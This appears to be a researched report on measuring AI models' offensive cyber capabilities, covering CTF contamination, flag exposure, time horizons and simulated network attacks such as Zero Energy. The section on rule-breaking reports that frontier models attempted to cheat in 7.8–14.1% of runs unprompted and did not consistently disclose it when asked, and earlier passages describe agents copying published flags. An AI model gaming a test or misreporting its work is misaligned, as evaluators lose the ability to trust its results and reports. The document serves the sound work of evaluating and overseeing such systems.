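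Looking up solutions had a larger effect. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Some of the increase may have come from legitimate research into techniques, which human competitors also do. But the logs contained 71 attempts to use an existing solution, and in 63 of those the agent copied the flag itself, so the final scores alone could overstate how much web search improved the agent's skill.

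Direct recall of flags seems to be a minor problem with current models. The six models in Milner and colleagues' study recovered 1,056 flags, and only 17 of those came from memory or an outside source. That count doesn't rule out a subtler form of contamination, in which a model remembers the published method and then carries it out, because this leaves the same record as discovering the method independently.

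### Tools, budgets and refusals

Poor tools make scores too low, which is the opposite of contamination's effect. UK AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold by refining the instructions, the command-line tool and the way the agent handled longer tasks. Success on a development set rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Reaching a 25% success rate also took about 13% of the tokens needed with an unoptimised scaffold.

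The right scaffold also depends on the model. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that the best pairings of model and scaffold scored up to 2.6 times as high as others in CAIBench's attack-and-defence contests. This is compatible with the similar results of Claude Code and the specially built agents on web challenges. Claude Code already gives a model capable general tools, and further architecture may add little to them.

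In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, solved 76.1% of Cybench challenges with spending capped at $0.80 and 86.4% with the full budget of $2.10. The lower figure comes from replaying the same attempts with an earlier cut-off, so the extra money alone accounts for the difference.

More tokens do not make up for a weak model, though. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) compared ten models on ten challenges. The models' average use ranged from 8.8 million to 58.1 million tokens per run. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, used fewer tokens than several models that did worse.

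A low score can also result from refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 9.4% of Cybench because it refused the other 90.6% of attempts. It succeeded every time it did not refuse, so the 9.4% does not measure its ability. It may have refused the harder or more dangerous-looking challenges more often, so its success rate without refusals could be below 100%. Two smaller versions of the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 79.5% and 65.8%.

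Faults in the test environment lower scores too. Milner and colleagues ran six models on Cybench, including GPT-5.5, and the median model recovered the flag in only 36% of attempts, far below the 94.1% that GPT-5.5 achieved in the other test. A median over six models should be lower than the best model's score, but that alone doesn't explain such a large gap. A tight budget is unlikely to be the cause, since each attempt could spend up to $3. In at least one Cybench run, the agent could not reach the target because the network connection repeatedly failed. If this happened often, many of the recorded failures were not due to a lack of cybersecurity skill.

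### Rule-breaking during tests

In a challenge, an agent's task is to break into one system while following rules about everything else. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, taken to reach the goal by an unintended route. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

All five models in the analysis attempted to cheat in some of their runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

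| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

For GPT-5.4, the rate is 67 of 475 runs, which matches five attempts at each of 95 tasks. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Training methods seem to matter more. The rates are lower bounds because the institute reviewed the runs with an AI monitor, which can miss cases.

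These figures count attempts, which may not have produced a flag. If all 67 of those runs ended with an improperly obtained flag that the institute counted, GPT-5.4's score across all tasks would be about 14 percentage points too high, which is the worst case. The error could be larger at expert level if models cheat mainly when they can't find the intended solution.

The effect on UK AISI's published scores should be far smaller. Staff read the transcripts of its capability evaluations by hand, and as far as the institute knows, cheating has not inflated any published result. Manual review is a reasonable safeguard, but reviewers can still miss cheating. Asking the models whether they cheated is no substitute, because their answers did not consistently disclose it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

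Manual review is slow, so an organisation that must report before a model's release may not have time for it. Cheating can also invalidate an evaluation. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete.

### Private tasks and the evidence behind a flag

An evaluator can avoid most contamination by writing new challenges and keeping them private. Irregular does this with its Atomic Tasks, which it designs to avoid overlap with public challenge sets. A model can't have memorised their solutions and won't find them online. The rise from near zero to 60% on Irregular's hard tasks is therefore better evidence of progress than the similar rise on Cybench, although outsiders can't inspect the tasks and have to trust Irregular's account of how hard they are and whether they work properly.

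Evaluators call it exposure when a designer leaves the flag somewhere an agent can read it without attacking anything. This can happen as easily in a private challenge as in a public one. Human competitors might overlook the flag, but an agent that searches every file will find it.

To find out how often a flag reflects a real attack, Milner and colleagues examined the full record of each attempt. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, one attempt at each of 240 public challenges. Two AI judges then looked for the first action that really exploited the target and checked whether it came before the flag appeared. The models recovered 1,056 flags in total, which the researchers sorted by the evidence behind them:

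- 72.9% followed an attack that the model had carried out.
- 10.9% came from reasoning that a human reviewer confirmed, without an observable attack.
- 16.2% had neither kind of support.

Exposure accounted for most of the unsupported flags (151). In one of the rarer cases, a model had to download and run a program to get the flag but could not download it. It still output the correct flag, with a statement that the challenge was well known, and an ordinary scoring program would have counted this as a success.

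Counting only flags that followed an executed attack lowered every model's score by about 17 to 23 percentage points. This standard is strict because it also rejects flags backed by confirmed reasoning, even though reasoning alone can solve some challenges, such as breaking a weak cipher. If confirmed reasoning also counts, evidence supports almost 84% of the flags.

How much the strict standard changed the picture depended on the challenge set. The table gives the median across the six models:

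| Challenge set | Attempts that recovered the flag | Flags that followed an executed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| InterCode | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

The median model recovered 87% of the Hack The Box flags, and most of those flags followed an attack, as the stricter test requires. The recovery rate on InterCode was almost as high, but over a third of the flags recovered there did not follow an attack. That share was at least as high on Cybench, although its challenges are harder than InterCode's, which are for beginners.

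The stricter standard also changed the models' ranking. With all the sets combined, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. On the Hack The Box challenges it was close to zero. Most of the models already had similar scores, so small corrections could reorder them. A developer's claim to have the leading model on such a set therefore deserves little weight.

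The audit has errors too. Security researchers reviewed 92 attempts without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that none had. Some simple challenges are ambiguous even to human reviewers, because reading an exposed file can be either a shortcut or the intended solution.

A failure to find the flag is also hard to interpret, because the model may have come close. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* therefore divided each of its ten challenges into checkpoints and gave partial credit. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and only a few of the other models exceeded 20%. That average could mean that the model finished about a third of the challenges and made no progress on the rest, or that it got about a third of the way through each one.

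## Task length in human time: how fast the limit has moved

UK AISI estimates that in September 2025, Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 80% of cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Seven months later, two newer models completed nearly all of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Researchers express such results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given probability. Unlike a success rate, which can't exceed 100%, a time horizon can keep growing as long as the evaluator has longer tasks.

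### Calculating a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR. The method has four steps:

1. Experts do each task while the evaluator times them. If no expert has done a task, someone estimates the time.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and the evaluator records which attempts succeed.
3. The evaluator fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
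4. The evaluator reads off the task length at which the curve passes 50%, 80% or another chosen rate.

The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, explains that the theory predicts a student's chance of success from the gap between the student's ability and the difficulty of the question. METR's main idea was to use human time as the measure of difficulty. The formula can be written as

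p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, p(t) is the model's probability of success, h is the model's 50% horizon, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly p(t) falls as tasks get longer.

Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1. Each doubling of the task's length then halves the odds of success:

| Expert's time | Odds of success | Probability of success |
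|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The model's 80% horizon is therefore only 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. At 95% it would be about three minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/a), so it also depends on the slope a. With a slope of 2 it would be 30 minutes, and with a slope of 0.5 it would be less than four. A reader who sees a horizon without its success rate can easily misjudge it by a factor of four or more.

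An 80% horizon of 15 minutes means that the model succeeds in about 80% of attempts, averaged across tasks that take humans 15 minutes. Its success rate can vary between those tasks, so it might always complete four out of five and never complete the other.

### UK AISI's estimates

UK AISI calculates horizons from its suite of self-contained tasks and usually reports them at an 80% success rate. It then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models of their time. The curve gives a doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double.

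In November 2025 the institute estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in text before they answer. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

The size of the surprise is easy to work out roughly. After m months, a horizon that doubles every d months has grown by a factor of 2^(m/d). The table starts from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes and treats that model as if it lay exactly on the trend:

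| Doubling time | Predicted 80% horizon in April 2026 | When the horizon would reach eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 29 minutes | Around January 2029 |
| 4.7 months | 45 minutes | Around August 2027 |

Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. It did not always solve the sixth within the token limit, but it succeeded every time without the limit.

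Six tasks are too few to show that either model's 80% horizon is eight hours, because a model that could do only 60% of such tasks would still complete all of a random six about 5% of the time. The results do make the predicted 45 minutes very unlikely. If Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 45 minutes and a slope of 1, it would complete an eight-hour task 27% of the time, and its chance of completing all six would be about 1 in 2,400. With a slope of 0.5, that chance would be about 3%. The models therefore very probably beat the trend, but by an unknown amount.

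UK AISI shows this uncertainty by recalculating each horizon 1,000 times from random resamples of the tasks and attempts. For the two newest models, the resulting range extends very far upward. The vertical axis of the institute's chart reaches four days, according to The Decoder's *new claude mythos becomes the first ai model to clear all cyberattack*. The longest task in the suite is 12 hours, so any value near the top of the chart is an extrapolation far beyond the tasks tested.

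The institute leaves open whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. They appeared within weeks of each other, which is too close together to estimate a new doubling time.

UK ministers told businesses in a letter on 15 April 2026 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every four months, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. Rounding 4.7 months down to four raises the implied growth in the time horizon over a year from almost sixfold to eightfold. The figure measures task length, but the letter applied it to cyber capabilities in general, which UK AISI's tasks only partly cover.

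### The token cap

When UK AISI calculates time horizons, it uses a simple scaffold and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. It accepts that this understates what the models can do. It fixes the token budget so that old and new models can be compared, and because without a cap the newest models fail too rarely for a logistic curve to be fitted, so no horizon can be calculated.

A larger token budget can greatly lengthen a model's horizon. Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia, measured cyber horizons for models up to early 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that the horizons of recent models doubled every 5.7 months, so the larger budget gave a gain equal to about ten months of progress.

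The cap probably distorts the time horizon's growth rate as well as its level. UK AISI has found that recent models gain more from a higher cap than earlier models do. If that also holds for its self-contained tasks, the horizon would have grown faster without a cap, and the published doubling times are too long.

### Human times and small samples

Most of the institute's human times are estimates, and estimates for the same task can differ considerably. An AISI paper gives an expert's time for the cyber range "The Last Ones" as 14 hours, while later publications give about 20. The difference is about half a doubling, or roughly two and a half months of progress at the February rate.

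An error that affects every task by the same proportion has little effect on the doubling time. If all the human times were 40% too long, every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the growth rate would not change. Errors that grow with task length do distort the doubling time. If the estimators overestimated long tasks by a larger proportion than short ones, newer models would seem to have improved faster than they had. This is a real risk because the institute has timed few experts on the longest tasks.

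UK AISI acknowledges that different experts could have been faster or slower, and that another sample of long tasks might have suited the models better or worse. Statistical methods can't fix the sampling problem, because resampling the same six tasks doesn't show how models would do on other long tasks.

Another weakness is that the curve is based on few models. When the institute left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. These calculations did not include Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. No single model produced the result, but several together could still change it a lot. The estimate had already fallen from 8 months to 4.7 in a quarter of a year.

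### Other cyber estimates

The earliest trend study outside government was a self-funded project by Peters, a software engineer, who applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five sets in July 2025. Two sets contained short command-line exercises, some of which take an expert about a second. The other three were InterCode, a sample of NYU CTF Bench, and Cybench. The best models of the time had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every five months since 2019.

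Peters acknowledged several weaknesses in the study. Each model had one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls on the harder challenges. Only the Cybench times came from real competitions, and he had estimated most of the others with an AI model's help. Many tasks were probably in the models' training data. He caught models searching the web for published solutions several times before he restricted their network access. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than larger ones, which he thought was most likely noise.

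In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters and his colleague Jack Payne planned to correct much of this by adding real software vulnerabilities, running each model three to five times and paying a professional to estimate how long the tasks take humans. The work became the Lyptus study. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* that his grant led to the founding of Lyptus, so the two studies are not independent.

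The new study used seven benchmarks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the times for 291 tasks. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours, and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, or every 9.8 months measured from 2019 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 452*).

Most of the increase between the two studies, from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours in eight months, must come from changes in measurement, such as better time estimates, different tasks and a budget of two million tokens instead of a limit on tool calls. Otherwise, the increase would imply a doubling every seven weeks, which is much faster than the trend within either study.

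The doubling times since 2019 also differ, at 5 and 9.8 months. Both studies begin with GPT-2, which could barely follow instructions. Peters scored it zero on all the CTFs without running it, so its place on the curve depends only on the short command-line exercises. Counting back from six minutes at a doubling every five months gives GPT-2 a horizon of well under a second. According to The Decoder, Lyptus estimated 30 seconds. Trends that start with such models deserve little weight, and the estimates for 2024 onwards are more useful.

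An AI agent's time horizon also depends on which people it is compared with. Researchers compared AI agents with human teams on the same new challenges in *Cyber Apocalypse*, a Hack The Box competition held in March 2025. Of the human teams, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports a horizon calculated against the top 1% of teams. The same agents would have a longer horizon if they were compared with a typical team, which is slower.

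### Comparison with software engineering

Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes on software tasks, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Peters also tested o3 in his 2025 study, but the best models in that study reached only about six minutes on cyber tasks.

Peters offers two explanations for such a gap. First, his human times came largely from elite competition teams or from estimates based on them, while METR had hired professional developers, who were probably slower. Second, a programmer usually gets an error message and can correct the code, but an exploit with one wrong step may fail without any hint of why. The hours-long horizons in the Lyptus study suggest that differences in measurement explain a large part of the gap, though the study changed too many things at once to separate the causes.

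The time horizons for cyber and software tasks differ much less in growth rate than in length. Using METR's results from o1-preview onwards, UK AISI calculated that the 80% horizon on software tasks doubles every 4.2 months, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Its doubling time for cyber tasks is only slightly longer at 4.7 months, and the range it found when leaving out individual models, 4.1 to 5.0 months, includes the 4.2-month software figure. Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months is longer still, but it refers to 50% success and includes earlier models from 2024.

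UK AISI and METR built their task suites for different skills and still found similar growth, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of tasks. The agreement is weaker evidence about future growth, because the two organisations tested many of the same models, and Peters suggests that the same advances in training and computing drive both trends. If those advances slowed, both horizons would probably grow more slowly.

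### Horizons after May 2026

UK AISI published the newest known cyber horizons in May 2026, for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. When AISI compared open and closed models in mid-2026, it kept the cap of 2.5 million tokens but reported average success rates instead of horizons.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the institute acknowledged that cyber progress in 2026 had outrun its forecasts, which it had revised upwards all year.

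The times published for these runs measure how long the model ran, whereas a horizon measures how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap in the horizon tests.

Measuring a new time horizon would require timing experts on tasks that take well over 12 hours. Timing five experts on each of 20 tasks that take a working week would require about 4,000 hours of skilled labour, and models might be able to solve most of the tasks before the timing was finished.

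## Attacks on simulated networks

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in all 12 attempts. In April that year, the best model that UK AISI had tested completed an attack on a much weaker network in 3 of 10 attempts. Both results come from cyber ranges, where attacks are long and count as high-complexity tasks.

### Why a chain is harder than its parts

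If an agent has the same chance p of completing each step, independently of the others and without retrying, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. For 32 steps, the length of UK AISI's range "The Last Ones", this gives:

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

An agent that succeeds at 99% of individual steps does only slightly better on a test of single skills than one that succeeds at 95%, but it completes a 32-step attack nearly four times as often.

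The formula is only a guide, because real agents can retry. With two independent tries at each step, an agent with a 95% chance per try would complete 99.75% of steps, and its chance of finishing the chain would rise from 19% to 92%. But retries are seldom independent. An agent that failed because it lacks a skill will probably fail again, and if it can never do one of the 32 steps, it can't finish the chain.

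The steps also depend on each other. Mapping the network carefully at the start makes many later steps easier, and an agent that overlooks a password early on may get stuck ten steps later. An agent that succeeds at one step is therefore more likely to succeed at others, which can make the chance of finishing higher than the formula predicts.

A chain of steps also requires work that isn't part of any single step. A CTF solver is given one target and knows that it has a flaw. In a network, the agent must decide which machines to investigate, remember what it has tried and recognise when something it found on one machine is useful on another. At the village library, reading a note on the web server and logging in to the office computer with a known password are both easy, but the agent still has to realise that the note contains that password.

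### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and has to find a route that the designers planted. UK AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an attack on industrial control systems, the computers that operate physical equipment. SpecterOps, a US security company, designed and built the ranges with AISI, according to an AISI statement in the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

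Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, UK AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 initially completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to gentic.news, while UK AISI later reported 3 of 10.

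Ten attempts are few, so these counts are compatible with a wide range of underlying success rates. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Completed runs of The Last Ones | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5, initial result | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
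| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

GPT-5.5's extra success is not meaningful by itself. Even the rise from 3 to 6 for Mythos Preview could be chance. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more would appear in about 37% of such comparisons. The newer version's results on Cooling Tower are further evidence that it was better.

The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs. It completed all 32 steps in three of them, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Under the simple formula, an agent that finishes 30% of the time would average only about 12 steps in its failed runs. Mythos Preview got further than that, which suggests that the hardest steps come late in the attack.

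The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the attempt hardly tested its ability to attack the industrial part. The newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The individual steps are also harder on Cooling Tower than on The Last Ones, so a model can fail Cooling Tower more often even though it has seven steps and The Last Ones has 32. If the steps within each range were equally hard and independent, the newer Mythos Preview's results would imply a success rate of about 98% per step on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower.

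### Larger token budgets

UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, 40 times the cap it uses to calculate time horizons. Models kept making progress on The Last Ones as the budget grew, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. The institute expects that the model would have scored higher with a larger budget.

Extra tokens probably matter more in an attack on a network than in a short challenge, because there are more false leads and more mistakes to recover from. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, perhaps because older models use theirs to repeat the same failed approach.

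There is less evidence for budgets above 10 million tokens. For Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models, AISI averaged results over 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 runs beyond that. AISI did not run GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7 past 10 million, so it is unknown how far they would have got with 100 million.

Token budgets also matter for judging risk, because an attacker needs only a modest amount of money to raise them, whereas building a better scaffold takes skill. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest range used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 100 million tokens would cost about $230.

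### AgentCyberRange

Outside researchers can't run AISI's ranges, but *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in China, provides an open alternative. It has one set of tasks for breaking into web applications and another for spreading through a network after the first break-in. The network tasks use eight ranges with 156 machines in total. Only 43 of these belong to an attack chain, and the other 113 are decoys, much as most machines in a real company don't help an intruder get further.

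The agent receives the address of one machine and has to take over as much of the network as it can. A program checks each success on the machine itself rather than relying on the agent's claims. The researchers tested six models, each in a general-purpose coding agent, with three attempts per task.

GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.7% of the network tasks on average. The other five averaged between 5.7% and 15.0%. If there were 41 tasks in total, which would fit the percentages, GPT-5.5 completed about 13 in a typical attempt and 18 in at least one of its three attempts. The best agents took over nearly everything in some ranges but never got past the entry point in others.

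The same agent's results also varied between attempts. GPT-5.5 once tried a ready-made exploit against a vulnerable service and failed. In another attempt at the same machine, it wrote its own exploit and succeeded. It evidently had the skill to break in but did not apply it reliably, which is a problem when an attack requires a chain of successful steps.

Liu and colleagues found two common reasons why agents failed on the networks. Agents wasted many actions on decoys because they were poor at judging which machines were worth attacking. They also gathered too little information from the machines they had taken over. In one range, an agent that had broken into a company's internal wiki was meant to search it for passwords, use them to open a code repository, and find a flaw in a program stored there. The agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it properly, so they never discovered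 the route to the repository.

With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 46.3%. The most detailed hints included a map of the network and the weaknesses in its machines. GPT-5.5 still failed more than half the tasks with this help, so finding the weaknesses cannot be its only difficulty.

The web tasks had a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from a site's front page, but only 11% of those six away. A decline of this size would result if about a quarter of the remaining attempts failed at each further interaction, though the deeper flaws may also have been harder in other ways.

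The limits on each attempt probably lowered the scores. An agent had at most 500 actions and two hours for a network task, and GPT-5.5 used 85 minutes on average. Longer attacks, such as those on AISI's hardest range, would not fit in that time. Refusals also affected the comparison, since Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 12 attempts for safety reasons and the researchers left those out of its score.

### The design of Zero Energy

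After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges. It worked with SpecterOps for five months to design, build and secure the hardest, Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on cyber defence, helped review the security architecture.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that the network has three "forests", one each for corporate, management and research systems. A forest is a group of accounts and machines under common control in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing Windows networks. An intruder who takes over the corporate forest does not automatically control the research systems.

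The company's protections include:

- Single sign-on: staff use one central login service, so there are fewer separate passwords to steal.
- A dedicated administration workstation: administrators do their most sensitive work on a separate machine, away from everyday email and browsing.
- Signed or encrypted internal traffic: an intruder can't easily alter or read what the machines send each other.
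- Endpoint protection: software on the machines detects and blocks suspicious programs.

The agent starts on a machine with standard security-testing tools. It can reach the network but has no login for the company's systems. It is told to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain but gets no advice on how to do it. As proof, it must recover the hash of the chief administrator's password, which is the scrambled form that the system stores.

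Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route, so models attacking it have no guarantee that a solution exists or is of reasonable difficulty. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another website's summary, reports that the NCSC's review had found no complete route to the goal. If so, the models found a way in that experienced reviewers had missed. But the reviewers may have examined only the design, which would not show a mistake made later in setting up the machines.

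### Twelve runs out of twelve

AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
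| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, each roughly a third of its median. The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect, though many headlines cited the fastest run.

Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it. A useful comparison would be with the time a human team takes to break into Zero Energy.

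GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74–100% for its success rate. A model with a true success rate of 73.5% would succeed in all 12 runs 2.5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's 11 of 11 gives an interval of about 72–100%, so the test can't show which of the two is more reliable, although GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly faster and cheaper. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, which gives a much wider interval of 26–88%. That network differs in difficulty from the one used to test the Astra models, so the percentages don't measure the gap between Mythos Preview and those models.

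The interval, with its lower bound of 74%, applies only to further attempts at Zero Energy under the same conditions. AISI's 12 runs all attacked this one network, so they don't show what share of hardened networks GPT-6.2 Astra could break into. If every run depended on the same mistake in the set-up, correcting it could lower the success rate a great deal.

Both the models' success and their methods surprised AISI. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. When a tool did not work, they repaired it or built another. According to Help Net Security, this work drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges, but those had planted attack routes and may have given models less reason to do research.

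Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used the range. AISI says that Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much, so the result doesn't show how fast models are improving.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less clear-cut than the table suggests, since AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. On short tasks it is close to the newer models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra on network attack exercises. Those exercises aren't the steps of Zero Energy, but they illustrate how much a small failure rate matters in a long attack. A model with a 94% chance of success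 at each step would complete only 14% of 32-step chains.

AISI says the result also supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, because the models met the condition for novel attacks. The range did not test OpenAI's alternative condition, which concerns zero-day exploits.

### Conditions that made the attack easier or harder

The most serious problem with the test was a misconfigured router, which let the agent make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The agent could therefore reach protected internal services, including the servers that control logins, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI says the models in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The models still had no login for the company's systems.

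Real networks contain such mistakes too, and exploiting one is a useful skill. But AISI had meant to test whether a model could also break in from outside, and these runs provide little evidence about whether it could. They do show that the models could take control of the research domain, starting with access to the internal services but no password.

Other conditions also favoured the models:

- Safeguards: AISI switched off the protections that normally make OpenAI's models refuse or limit help with attacks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets people who want broader access.
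- Disabled protection: a group of Windows security features, including one called Credential Guard that protects stored login secrets, did not work well with the simulation software, so it was off.
- Old patches: the machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. A flaw that Microsoft had fixed in the meantime would have remained open in November.
- A narrow goal: the agent only had to recover one password hash. It did not have to find valuable research, copy it out or keep its access for weeks.

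The agents had no internet access, which probably made the task harder, since they could not look up documentation or download tools.

The network's small size could have helped or hindered them. Zero Energy has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most companies. A smaller network gives an agent less to search and fewer ways to get lost, but it also has fewer weak points. Zero Energy has no employees, for instance, whom an agent could trick into giving away a password. AISI says a network without cloud services is unusual today, because most organisations use cloud-based logins and security tools. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do against a typical company.

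All three tested models come from one developer, and AISI has said that it expects to test models from other companies. Another reason to do so is that SpecterOps also works for OpenAI, which named it as a partner for simulated attacks in March 2025, according to SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026). Results from other developers' models would remove any question of whether the tested models had seen the range, though the partnership doesn't suggest that they had.

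### The missing defender

Zero Energy had software that automatically blocked suspicious programs, but no person or AI system watched the network and responded. The two earlier ranges did not even have this software. So none of the three tests whether a model can finish an attack while a defender is trying to stop it.

The omission matters because long attacks give a defender time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's lasted almost two days. A security team that noticed the intruder in the first hour could disconnect the affected machines or change the passwords. Even if each of 32 steps had only a 5% chance of provoking an effective response, an attacker would complete them all just 19% of the time.

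Some of AgentCyberRange's networks do include defences. They have antivirus software that removes known attack programs and decoy services that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. In a few, a simulated defender reacts to signs such as repeated failed logins. Liu and colleagues found that agents could get past the antivirus software by altering a blocked program until it worked. But the agents were easy to notice because they repeatedly accessed the decoys and left warnings in the logs.

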